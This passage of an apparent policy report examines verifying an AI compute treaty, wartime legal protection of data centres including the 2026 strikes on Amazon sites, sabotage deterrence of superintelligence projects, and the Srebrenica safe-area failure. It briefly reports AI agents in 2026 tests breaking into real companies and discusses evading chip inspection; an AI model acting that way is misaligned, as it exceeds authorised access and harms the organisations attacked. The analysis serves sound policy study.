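A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the 10^24 limit in less than two weeks, and inspectors might well miss it. But the model it produced would probably be weaker than models anyone can already download. The low limit gives inspectors a wide safety margin, because a site big enough to far exceed it should also be big enough to find.

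Governments could look for hidden sites through sales records, electricity use, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and tips from staff. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments realise what is at stake. If so, a treaty would get harder to verify with each year of delay.

More efficient training is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, 10^24 operations would achieve what 10^26 achieve now, and the safety margin would be gone. To keep up, the coalition would have to lower its limit of 16 chips to about five after a year and to less than one after three years. It would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

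For this reason, the draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The research ban is the weakest part of the plan because know-how is hard to contain. It would also face a legal fight in the United States, where courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately discovered nuclear secrets as classified from the moment they are discovered. But without the ban, the chip limits would gain only a few years.

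The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so it focuses on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a finished model could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor its use too, which is much harder. Agents in tests broke into real companies in 2026, so governments would be unwise to assume that running a finished model is harmless.

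### Spies and vetoes

Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be close to some of the most valuable software in the world. The draft would bar them from removing data or storage devices. But the technical body would see all the code and data for larger training runs and could demand copies of the resulting models. It would also share information about those runs with the American and Chinese governments.

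Secrets in new models would matter less than they do now, because legal models would all be small and use only approved methods. The greater danger is theft of the powerful models built before the agreement, which would still be running on the chips that inspectors came to check. Nobody could lawfully develop a stolen model much further while the agreement lasted, but the thief would have a head start if it collapsed. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and managed access would only partly reduce that risk.

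The draft would also give the US and Chinese governments great power over everyone else. They would choose the head of the technical body, could limit global chip production, and might be able to switch chips off remotely. Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips from members.

Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of a superintelligence. That will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others are being asked to accept a definite loss of freedom to avoid a danger that may never arise. The vetoes would stop the United States and China from using the coalition against each other, but would do little to protect India or Brazil if Washington and Beijing agreed. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the checking devices. This would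 protect third countries better if some of them were among the approvers.

A joint project with a monopoly would concentrate power even more, because one organisation would control both the computers and the best models. Belfield argues that a project run by several countries would still be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or a technology company.

### What have governments agreed so far?

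No government has agreed to let a rival inspect its AI data centres. In September 2026 the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

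Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims involves a declared site, an inspection or a limit on computing power.

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the understanding on military AI, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Neither country has a way to check whether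 the other is keeping to it, and counting chips would not help, because the same chips can run a weapon with or without a person in charge.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Until then he had firmly opposed regulating AI, and he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it, as VOA reports. An agreement that gave Chinese inspectors a say over American training runs would be a sharp change of course.

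Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust. Either the United States or China could hesitate to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. American and Soviet inspectors were not stationed at each other's missile plants until 25 years later. The two governments could move faster on AI by declaring their largest data centres first. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one option, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100s and, a month later, moving on to those with more than 10,000. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are, so declaring them would reveal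 little.

A jointly run site in a neutral country looks more distant. Trump said in the same remarks on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it literally, American companies could not help with such a site, and their part in the Abu Dhabi campus would be at risk.

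## Can legal protection keep a site from being attacked?

A state that declared its AI sites under a treaty would reveal their locations to its rivals, so it would probably want a promise that nobody would attack them. The law of armed conflict already protects ordinary data centres, like all civilian buildings, but a data centre can lose that protection because of the work its computers do.

### When does a data centre become a target?

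The law divides all objects into civilian objects, which armies may not attack, and military objectives, which they may. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977) defines both. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but customary law holds them to the same basic rules, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

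An object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre's legal protection usually depends on how armed forces use it now or will use it later. A hall used to analyse drone footage for an army clearly contributes to military action, but one used only to store the personnel files of park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for a branch of the army. A cloud company's contract with a defence ministry is not enough either, because the particular building has to serve the military.

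A data centre can become a target if it runs or updates a military model. Having trained the model last year is not enough on its own, since destroying the site now would not disable the finished model. A site that only trains models may therefore be legally safer than one that also serves users, unless its next model is almost certain to go to an army.

The prevailing view is that attackers who doubt whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian. They may not attack it to find out. Yet Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had struck Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy.

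A building gets no extra legal protection for being important to civilians. There is no agreed list of civilian objects, and words such as "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect, as Just Security explains in a separate analysis. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but not to data centres.

### Military and civilian work in one building

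If an army rents 100 of the 10,000 servers in a commercial data hall and uses them to choose targets, the whole building can become a military objective, even though 99 per cent of its servers do civilian work. An attacker must still take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the other 9,900 servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat a building that can't be attacked in parts as a single military objective, so they would count harm to people and neighbouring buildings but not to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks attackers must count harm to any servers they can identify as purely civilian. Attackers would also have to use a more precise method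 if they could, such as hacking only the army's machines.

Many effects on civilians would not count under either view. If people in Dubai can't open their banking apps, the law treats that as an inconvenience unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object" that the law protects.

States have a duty to separate military computing from civilian computing where feasible. South Korea, for example, built a dedicated defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. A state that can't give military computing its own buildings could at least keep it out of those that serve hospitals and banks.

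Remote access makes a site's legal status easy to lose, because the army in this example could use the site without sending anyone there. The host government might not know about the rental, and might not even be at war. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a country at war might attack data centres in neutral states to cut off its enemy's cloud services.

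### The zones that the law provides

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 and Additional Protocol I provide for several kinds of protected zone. None was designed for computers, but each shows what a state has to give up in return for protection.

| Zone | Legal basis | Who creates it | What must stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and safety zone | Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 14 | A state, even in peacetime, though its enemy must agree to recognise it | Military transport and military defences |
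| Neutralised zone | Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 15 | The warring sides, by written agreement, in an area of fighting | Able-bodied fighters, and military work by the civilians who shelter there |
| Non-defended locality | Additional Protocol I, Article 59 | One side, by declaration, if the place meets the conditions | Combatants, mobile weapons, hostile acts and support for military operations |
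| Demilitarised zone | Additional Protocol I, Article 60 | Both sides, by agreement, in peace or war | Combatants, mobile weapons, hostile acts and all activity linked to the military effort |

Under Article 14 of the *Geneva Convention (IV)*, as published by Infoplease, safety zones are for people such as the wounded, the elderly, young children and their mothers. The ICRC explains that a zone's roads and vehicles may not carry soldiers or military supplies, even in transit, and that nobody may defend the zone by military means.

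Only the non-defended locality can start with one side's declaration. The ICRC's *Non-defended localities* says the other side must then either acknowledge the notice and refrain from attack, or reply that the place does not meet the conditions. The locality must be an inhabited place near the fighting and open to enemy occupation, so a government that declared its AI campus non-defended would be letting the enemy enter and take the chips.

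A demilitarised zone would suit an AI site best, because rivals could agree on the zone and its supervision in peacetime. If one side seriously broke the agreement, the other would no longer have to respect the zone's special status, but civilians would keep their ordinary protection.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 includes a model agreement that lets special commissions enter a safety zone at any time, and even live there, to check for breaches. If they find one, the government in charge has five days to correct it. If it doesn't, the enemy may stop recognising the zone. The American and Soviet inspectors who lived beside each other's missile plants from 1988 had a similar job.

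Military computing is much harder to spot than a gun. The same chips can be used to analyse hospital scans in the morning and select military targets in the afternoon, with no visible change in the building. Inspectors at a demilitarised AI site would need a list of approved customers and a reliable way to check what those customers were using the chips for. A promise not to attack the site would therefore depend on technical checks that researchers have not yet perfected.

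Large sites would face another difficulty. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers the size and duration of safety zones the greatest challenges to setting them up and running them safely. Under the 1949 model agreement, zones must be far from military objectives and large industrial establishments, and a five-gigawatt AI campus is itself a large industrial establishment.

### A red cross for computers

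A red cross painted on a hospital's roof is visible to a pilot but not to a hacker, who sees only the network address of the hospital's server. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem so that attackers can recognise protected systems and spare them (ICRC (2026)).

The current plan uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. A hospital would publish its emblem there as a digitally signed record, and an attacker's software could look for it before breaking in. Without the signature, an army could put the emblem on its own servers. Attackers would also need to check the record without revealing that they were planning an attack.

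In 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent passed a resolution supporting this work. The IETF, the internet standards body, then formed a working group to produce the requirements, the overall design and the technical protocol, strictly in that order. The group planned a final review of the requirements for November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026, when Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues published a new version, *Digital Emblems* (2026). States would also have to give the emblem legal force. Their options include amending the existing treaty protocols, adopting a new one or making unilateral declarations, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 Modern Warfare Timeless Emblems*.

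The emblem would mark protection that already exists under the law, so an AI company could not make its data centre immune by adding one. The charter in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* allows emblems based on other agreements, which might include a future AI treaty. Such an emblem could help an army's hackers avoid attacking a protected site by mistake, but it would not protect the building from drones, which don't check DNS records.

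### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near an Amazon data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. UNIDIR counts all three data centres as deliberate targets, but Just Security says it is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

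The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. They said the data centre in Bahrain had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", according to EnterpriseAM. No public evidence shows that any army was using these buildings. American rules generally require defence data to stay in the United States or on American bases, though officials can authorise exceptions.

Vincent Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Legal scholars cited by The Intercept (2026) said that military use can make a cloud company's buildings lawful targets. Both positions depend on who was using the servers, which outsiders don't know.

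An independent inspector might have been able to settle that question, but Iran might have attacked anyway. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as a way to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. Hitting a data centre full of bank records would serve those aims well. American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, according to civil-society reports cited by SMEX, a digital-rights organisation.

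Amazon's usual protection against disaster failed. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone goes down. The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

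On 15 September Amazon said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before April because Amazon advised them to after the first strike (Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026)).

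In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed the claim. Even if it is true, the strike hit a region that had already been offline for about three months.

An AI company at a protected site might find it harder to evacuate its data than Amazon's customers, who could copy their files abroad over fast connections. A site that guards model weights should have a deliberately slow connection, and if staff removed the speed limit whenever sirens sounded, a thief could take advantage of the confusion. The company could instead send an encrypted copy of the weights to another country in advance and keep the key somewhere else, but its chips would be much harder to replace.

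### The redesign in Abu Dhabi

Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in April. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The base hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. A missile meant for the base could hit the data centre, even though being near a base does not make a data centre a lawful target.

The report of a plan to disperse the campus across the UAE also relies on unnamed sources. Two of them expect the first phase to stay where it is and the rest to move to several locations, with some changes to protect the first phase from air attack. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including data the military uses, inside mountains. Three sources say the new design includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and another mentions blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters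 could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42 says work is going as planned, but that the project's details are under "continuous review".

These precautions would be sensible against Iranian drones, but they would make the campus less like any of the protected zones in international law. A safety zone is not allowed to have military defences, and an interceptor battery is itself a lawful target. Moving the military's data into separate mountain halls would help more legally, because the remaining sites would have a better claim to be purely civilian.

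Dispersal would make inspection harder. If the 26 square kilometres formed a single square, the fence would be about 20 kilometres long. Ten square sites with the same total area would need about 64 kilometres of fence and at least ten gates. The INF Treaty let each side keep 30 inspectors at a missile plant. With that many at each gate, ten gates would need 300 inspectors.

Counting chips at ten sites would also take more work than at one. Inspectors would have to repeat their random checks at every site to be as sure of each as they would be of a single site, which could mean 3,000 checks instead of 300. They would have to stop movement at all ten sites at once, or the operator could drive the same chips from one inspection to the next.

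The fences and gates themselves cost relatively little. EnterpriseAM cites security consultants who estimate that fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site. Ten sites would therefore cost at most $200 million to secure this way, while the first phase of the campus alone is expected to cost $30 billion. Slower training would be a bigger drawback of dispersal, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out.

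Underground halls would have fewer entrances to watch, but satellites would reveal less about what was being built. The government could reduce this problem by opening every site to inspectors before installing any chips. Merging sites, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty could require, would make inspection easier but expose more chips to a single missile.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

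*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for keeping AI data centres vulnerable. It contends that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before the rival gained sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else or lose control of the system.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state worried about a rival's AI project could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and later openly attack power plants or data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try for an AI monopoly. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

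A treaty that made AI sites immune from attack would remove part of this threat, giving a cheating government a safe place to train a forbidden model. Even without such a treaty, bombing another country's data centre in peacetime would normally violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

Critics have practical objections too. Researchers at RAND pointed out that nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to attack first, over something its rival has not yet finished. Governments could also misjudge a rival's progress, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls an "observability problem". A breakthrough in training methods would not show up on a satellite photograph, so a government might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The state it attacked might also have nuclear weapons and retaliate.

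Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that imperfect deterrence can still be the best option. This is a fair answer to the complaint about imperfect information, since AI companies leak information and states spy on one another. It is less convincing on escalation, because one mistaken attack on a nuclear power could be catastrophic.

The Iranian strikes are a poor test of the theory because Iran attacked commercial cloud services during a war, in countries without nuclear weapons, and was not trying to stop a superintelligence project. Builders in the region have mostly carried on despite the strikes. EnterpriseAM reports 2.2 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the Middle East, about twice the existing capacity. However, OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells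 clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The Emirates are evidently considering dispersing and hardening their sites in response to the threat, which would make later sabotage harder.

A treaty could avoid protecting violators by making a site's immunity conditional on inspection, as the 1949 model agreement did for safety zones. A site that refused inspectors would lose its special status, though an attacker would still have to obey the ordinary rules of war. The 1949 agreement's five-day grace period would be too long, because a government with 100,000 H100s could complete more than a third of a 10^26-operation training run in that time.

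## Why did the UN safe areas in Bosnia fail?

In May 1993 the two armies fighting over eastern Bosnia agreed to make the town of Srebrenica a demilitarised zone under Article 60 of Additional Protocol I. The UN Security Council had already declared the town a safe area, and a small UN force was stationed there. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb soldiers and police murdered more than 8,000 men and boys.

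The main official account is the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan. He had run UN peacekeeping during much of the war, so he was partly judging his own work, but he published material from classified files and accepted part of the responsibility on the UN's behalf. The Dutch government, whose soldiers were in the town when it fell, commissioned a separate history from the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation (NIOD). The resulting study, *Srebrenica* (2002), took more than five years.

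### The siege before the safe area

Bosnia's war began in April 1992. The Bosnian Serb army had inherited heavy weapons and officers from the Yugoslav army, and by early 1993 it held about 70 per cent of the country. Its soldiers and allied militias used terror to drive out non-Serbs, a practice known as ethnic cleansing. The Bosnian government's army, made up mostly of Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), had plenty of men but few heavy weapons, and a UN arms embargo made it hard to get more.

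Srebrenica lies in a mountain valley near the Serbian border. Bosniac fighters took the town in May 1992 and expanded the area they held around it, burning Serb villages and killing civilians. The Serb counter-offensive of early 1993 forced 50,000 to 60,000 people into about 150 square kilometres. That March, the French general who commanded UN forces in Bosnia visited the town and told a crowd that they were under UN protection.

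On 13 April Serb commanders threatened to enter the town within two days unless it surrendered and its Bosniac population left. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, saw two ways to save the people: sending in many more soldiers and supplies, or organising a large evacuation. The Council condemned the forced removal of civilians and declared a safe area instead.

### What did the Security Council promise?

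The Council passed three main resolutions in seven weeks.

| Resolution | What the Council decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 819, 16 April 1993 | Everyone must treat Srebrenica "and its surroundings" as a safe area, free from attack; Serb units must withdraw | Where the area ended; who would make the Serb units leave; whether Bosniac fighters had to disarm |
| 824, 6 May 1993 | Sarajevo, Tuzla, Žepa, Goražde and Bihać are safe areas too; Serb units must withdraw far enough to stop being a threat | The boundaries; how far was far enough; how 50 extra unarmed observers could enforce any of it |
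| 836, 4 June 1993 | The UN force is to "deter attacks" and may use force, "acting in self-defence", in reply to bombardment, incursions or blocked convoys; governments may support it with air power | Whether soldiers should fight for the area or only for themselves; who would supply the troops |

The drafters of the third resolution deliberately avoided the words "protect" and "defend", according to the United Nations report. The Russian representative nevertheless said UN forces would stop any attack by all necessary means, including armed force. The American representative said her government voted for the resolution "with no illusions". Venezuela abstained and predicted that the areas would not be safe at all.

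The UN Secretariat had been just as cautious about the first resolution. It told the UN's military commander that the text did not require his soldiers to establish or protect a safe area.

The vague boundaries soon caused trouble. When Serb forces attacked Goražde in 1994, nobody could say exactly where the safe area began, and the attackers kept about 15 per cent of the land people had assumed was inside it. At Bihać, the UN gave the Serb forces an exact boundary only after they had begun their attack, and they crossed it a week later. Srebrenica had an agreed boundary, but the UN apparently lost the map showing it.

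### 34,000 troops or 7,600?

UN commanders estimated that they needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the six areas through strength. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali also offered a "light option" of about 7,600 troops, which would rely on the threat of air attack, and the Security Council chose it.

Even those troops came slowly. Fewer than 3,000 had arrived after nearly seven months, and the last arrived after about a year. None of the five countries that had sponsored Resolution 836 initially offered any. The United Nations report quotes the departing UN commander in Bosnia as saying that he had stopped reading the resolutions and that there was a "fantastic gap" between them and the means to carry them out.

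Several Muslim countries offered large numbers of troops, but the Secretariat doubted that the Bosnian Serbs would let them in. Non-aligned members of the Council proposed exempting Bosnia from the arms embargo so that it could defend itself, but the proposal failed with six votes in favour and nine abstentions. Britain argued that it would be hard to combine arms deliveries with peacekeeping. The Council had therefore declined to defend the areas properly or to let the Bosnian government buy the weapons to do so.

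Commanders had to fill the gap with air power, which they could use in two ways. Close air support targeted forces that were firing on UN soldiers at that moment. Air strikes could hit more distant targets for a wider military or political purpose, and needed the consent of both UN and NATO commanders.

The first serious test of the safe areas came at Goražde, which Serb forces attacked on 31 March 1994, when the UN had only eight unarmed observers there. NATO aircraft bombed Serb positions on 10 and 11 April, and the shelling stopped both times. Serb forces then took about 150 UN personnel hostage and shot down a NATO aircraft. They halted their advance only after NATO threatened much wider strikes. UN officers concluded that the Serb army had advanced in steps, pausing after each to see whether NATO would respond.

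### Weapons in Srebrenica

The UN's officers in Bosnia could not enforce the Security Council's demand that Serb units withdraw, so they negotiated an agreement that disarmed the weaker side first. On 18 April 1993 the Bosnian army agreed to hand over its weapons in Srebrenica to the UN in return for a ceasefire, a company of UN troops and the evacuation of the wounded. About 170 UN soldiers, most of them Canadian, arrived the same day.

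The agreement didn't define the area to be disarmed. The Bosnian commander, Sefer Halilović, and apparently the UN thought it covered only the town, while the Serb side thought it covered the whole enclave. Halilović later said he ordered his men not to give up any working weapons. They handed in about 300, many of them broken, and a few heavy weapons with almost no ammunition. They moved many of their rifles to the countryside.

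The UN Secretariat told the commander of the UN force not to be too zealous in demilitarizing Srebrenica and ruled out house-to-house searches for weapons. On 21 April the force issued a press statement headed "Demilitarization of Srebrenica a success".

The second agreement, on 8 May, covered the whole enclave and nearby Žepa. Under it, the Bosniacs would disarm first, and the Serb army would then pull back the heavy weapons that threatened them. The Secretariat warned that the Council would not accept this sequence. The Bosniacs kept many light weapons, and the Serb heavy weapons stayed within range.

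Fighters and arms continued to move in and out of the safe areas. Men walked at night between Srebrenica and Žepa. Bosnian helicopters flew between Žepa and government territory about 50 kilometres away until Serb forces shot one down in May 1995. Someone smuggled in anti-tank missiles, but nobody in Srebrenica knew how to use them. UN soldiers tried to disarm any armed Bosniac they met but had limited success.

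The Dutch peacekeepers in Srebrenica had little chance of sealing the enclave. In early 1995 their battalion had about 600 soldiers there, roughly 300 of them infantry. It began the year with eight observation posts, each manned by about seven soldiers, on a boundary of about 50 kilometres. That was one post for every six kilometres of wooded hills. The soldiers could watch a road, but people could easily walk past them in the forest.

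### The besieger controlled the road

The Bosnian Serb army had much better control of what entered Srebrenica, because every convoy had to pass through its territory. Its officers decided which trucks could go through, what they carried and which UN soldiers could travel with them. In 1993 they readily let in empty trucks to collect evacuees but were reluctant to let in food. UN investigators concluded that the army aimed to cause extreme hardship rather than outright starvation.

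The restrictions tightened in 1995 and affected the Dutch soldiers as well:

- Fuel deliveries stopped on 18 February, so the battalion borrowed fuel from UNHCR and patrolled on foot.
- From 26 April no Dutch soldier could enter or leave. About 150 who had gone on leave could not get back.
- The soldiers received no fresh food, meat or dairy products after May.
- The Serb army blocked spare parts and engineering equipment.
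- In June UNHCR could meet only 30 per cent of its food target for the people of Srebrenica.

The UN commander in Bosnia suggested supplying the eastern enclaves by helicopter, with NATO aircraft ready to respond if Serb forces interfered. His superior thought Serb forces would probably shoot. He asked the countries that would have to supply the troops and aircraft about the plan, and they did not respond favourably.

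The Dutch commander wrote in early June that his battalion was a hostage and could no longer respond to events. Later that month he wrote that the battalion was no longer willing or able to be impartial. Neither message seems to have reached the UN's regional leadership in Zagreb.

The Bosnian Serb army showed that it could deter NATO air strikes by taking hostages. In late May 1995, after NATO air strikes near Sarajevo, it seized hundreds of UN personnel. On 3 June it attacked a Dutch observation post at the southern edge of the Srebrenica enclave. The Dutch commander asked for close air support, but officers above him discouraged the request, apparently because of the hostages, and the Dutch gave up the post.

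### July 1995

The main attack began before dawn on 6 July. The acting Bosniac commander asked the Dutch for the weapons his side had handed in two years earlier. They refused, and one of the Dutch commander's superiors later explained that defending the enclave was the UN's responsibility. That afternoon a Serb tank fired on a Dutch post, and the Dutch commander requested close air support. The UN's chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request because he thought the rules allowed air support only as a last resort.

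Bad weather kept 7 July fairly quiet. On 8 July the Serb army resumed its attack on the post, and the chief of staff discouraged another request. The Dutch soldiers left without returning fire. As they withdrew, a Bosniac fighter, who wanted them to stay, shot at their vehicle and killed one of them. Boutros-Ghali met his senior officials for the region in Geneva that day, and nobody mentioned Srebrenica.

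By the evening of 9 July, Serb forces were a kilometre from the town and holding 30 Dutch soldiers. The UN's top general in the region, the Force Commander in Zagreb, ordered the Dutch to block the roads from the south. He warned the Serb army that NATO would attack if it fired on that blocking position. The United Nations report suggests that this wording may have led Serb commanders to think they could attack the Bosniacs safely if they left the Dutch alone.

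The warning came at a critical point. Serb documents and later statements by Serb officials indicate that the army first planned to take only part of the enclave. It decided to take the whole town when its officers judged that the UN would not or could not stop it.

On 10 July about 50 Dutch soldiers with six armoured vehicles tried to hold four roads. Serb infantry appeared above the town that evening. The Dutch fired flares and then machine guns over the infantry's heads, and asked again for air support. UN officers in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved the request, but the Force Commander in Zagreb put off using the aircraft. The Council had meanwhile received a briefing with serious errors. It heard that Bosniacs had fired on a Dutch vehicle, although the Dutch had already concluded that a Serb tank was probably responsible. The briefing also omitted the earlier requests for air support.

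NATO aircraft were in the air early on 11 July, but confusion over the request delayed them, and they had to return to Italy to refuel. Two Dutch F-16s dropped bombs at about 2.40 pm, when Serb soldiers were already entering the town. The Serb army threatened to kill its Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees, and the air attacks ended.

More than 20,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, fled to the Dutch base at Potočari. Up to 15,000 others, nearly all men and boys, set out in a column through the forest towards Tuzla. At Potočari, Serb soldiers separated the men and boys from their families and put the women and children on buses. Serb forces shelled the column and captured thousands of people from it.

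Over the next few days, Bosnian Serb soldiers and police shot their prisoners at a warehouse, a farm, a dam and other places, and buried them in mass graves. They later dug up many of the bodies with heavy machinery and moved them to hide the evidence. Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024) reports that at least 8,372 people were killed.

The men who ordered these murders and the men who carried them out are responsible for them, and nothing that the Bosniac fighters, the Dutch soldiers or the Council did reduces their guilt. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, and political leader, Radovan Karadžić, of genocide, and both received life sentences.

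In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the damages over the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch soldiers had sent out of their base near Srebrenica. The court chose that share because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if the soldiers had let them stay.

### Did incomplete disarmament cause the attack?

Some people blame the fall of Srebrenica on the weapons and fighters that the UN failed to control, and there is evidence for part of this. In March 1994 Boutros-Ghali complained that Bosnian troops were resting, training and firing at Serb positions from inside safe areas. At Bihać that October, the Bosnian army launched a large offensive commanded from a headquarters in the town, and the UN judged that this contributed to the Serb attack that followed.

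NIOD also took the armed presence at Srebrenica seriously. It considered the demilitarisation hardly observed in practice, and described small Bosnian attacks as deliberate attempts to tie down Serb troops who might otherwise have gone to Sarajevo. In June 1995 the fighters in Srebrenica received orders to create such a diversion, though some local leaders feared it would give the Serb army a pretext. On 26 June they raided the village of Višnjica, burned several houses, killed two or four people and stole about 100 sheep.

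The raid was apparently the Srebrenica defenders' largest operation in the two years of the safe area. Serb forces had attacked the Dutch post more than three weeks earlier and had shelled Srebrenica three days before the raid. Mladić had told the UN in March that he might attack the eastern enclaves. Serb leaders had also tried to get Srebrenica through land swaps in the 1993 peace talks.

The United Nations report accepts that the Bosniacs did not fully disarm, but finds no credible evidence that their raids provoked the July offensive. Dutch soldiers thought the raids had little military importance, and even Serb sources admitted that the fighters in Srebrenica posed no serious threat. According to the report, Serb leaders exaggerated the raids as a pretext for pursuing one of their main war aims, a continuous and ethnically pure territory along the Drina river. Taking the enclave would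 also free their troops to fight elsewhere.

Annan's and NIOD's accounts are compatible on this point, because the Bosnian army could have wanted to tie down Serb troops and Serb leaders could have wanted the land either way.

The other safe areas offer a rough comparison.

| Safe area | Limits on weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica | Agreement to disarm the enclave, partly carried out | Serb forces captured it in July 1995 |
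| Žepa | Same agreement | Serb forces captured it later that month |
| Goražde | Agreement to demilitarise the centre after the 1994 attack | Lost territory but survived |
| Bihać | No full demilitarisation | Survived a major attack in 1994 |
| Tuzla | No full demilitarisation | Shelled, but never captured |
| Sarajevo | Limits on heavy weapons from 1994, including UN collection points | Besieged and shelled, but never captured |

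The two areas that fell, Srebrenica and Žepa, were the only ones with an agreement to disarm the whole enclave. They were also small, isolated and close to Serbia, so disarming them may not have caused their fall. But their fall is evidence against the view that disarmament alone would have kept them safe. In Žepa, the UN returned the stored weapons on 8 July, and the enclave still fell.

Completely disarming the safe areas would have denied Serb leaders an excuse but left the people there even more exposed. Bosnia's UN ambassador made this argument in December 1994, when he objected to disarming the areas without a firm promise to defend them.

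The 1993 agreements had some value. Security Council members who visited Srebrenica that April thought the first agreement had probably prevented a massacre. The enclave then had two fairly calm years, although the Serb army could end the calm whenever it chose.

### A safe area without a defence

The safe area at Srebrenica failed more because the Security Council was unwilling to defend it than because the Bosniacs there had rifles. That unwillingness is why the UN accepted one-sided disarmament, why its convoys needed Serb permission and why a few hundred soldiers faced tanks without reliable air support. The UN did lack a control over supplies, since it could not keep its own road open. Governments would have had to risk a fight with the Serb army to open it, which they had declined to do.

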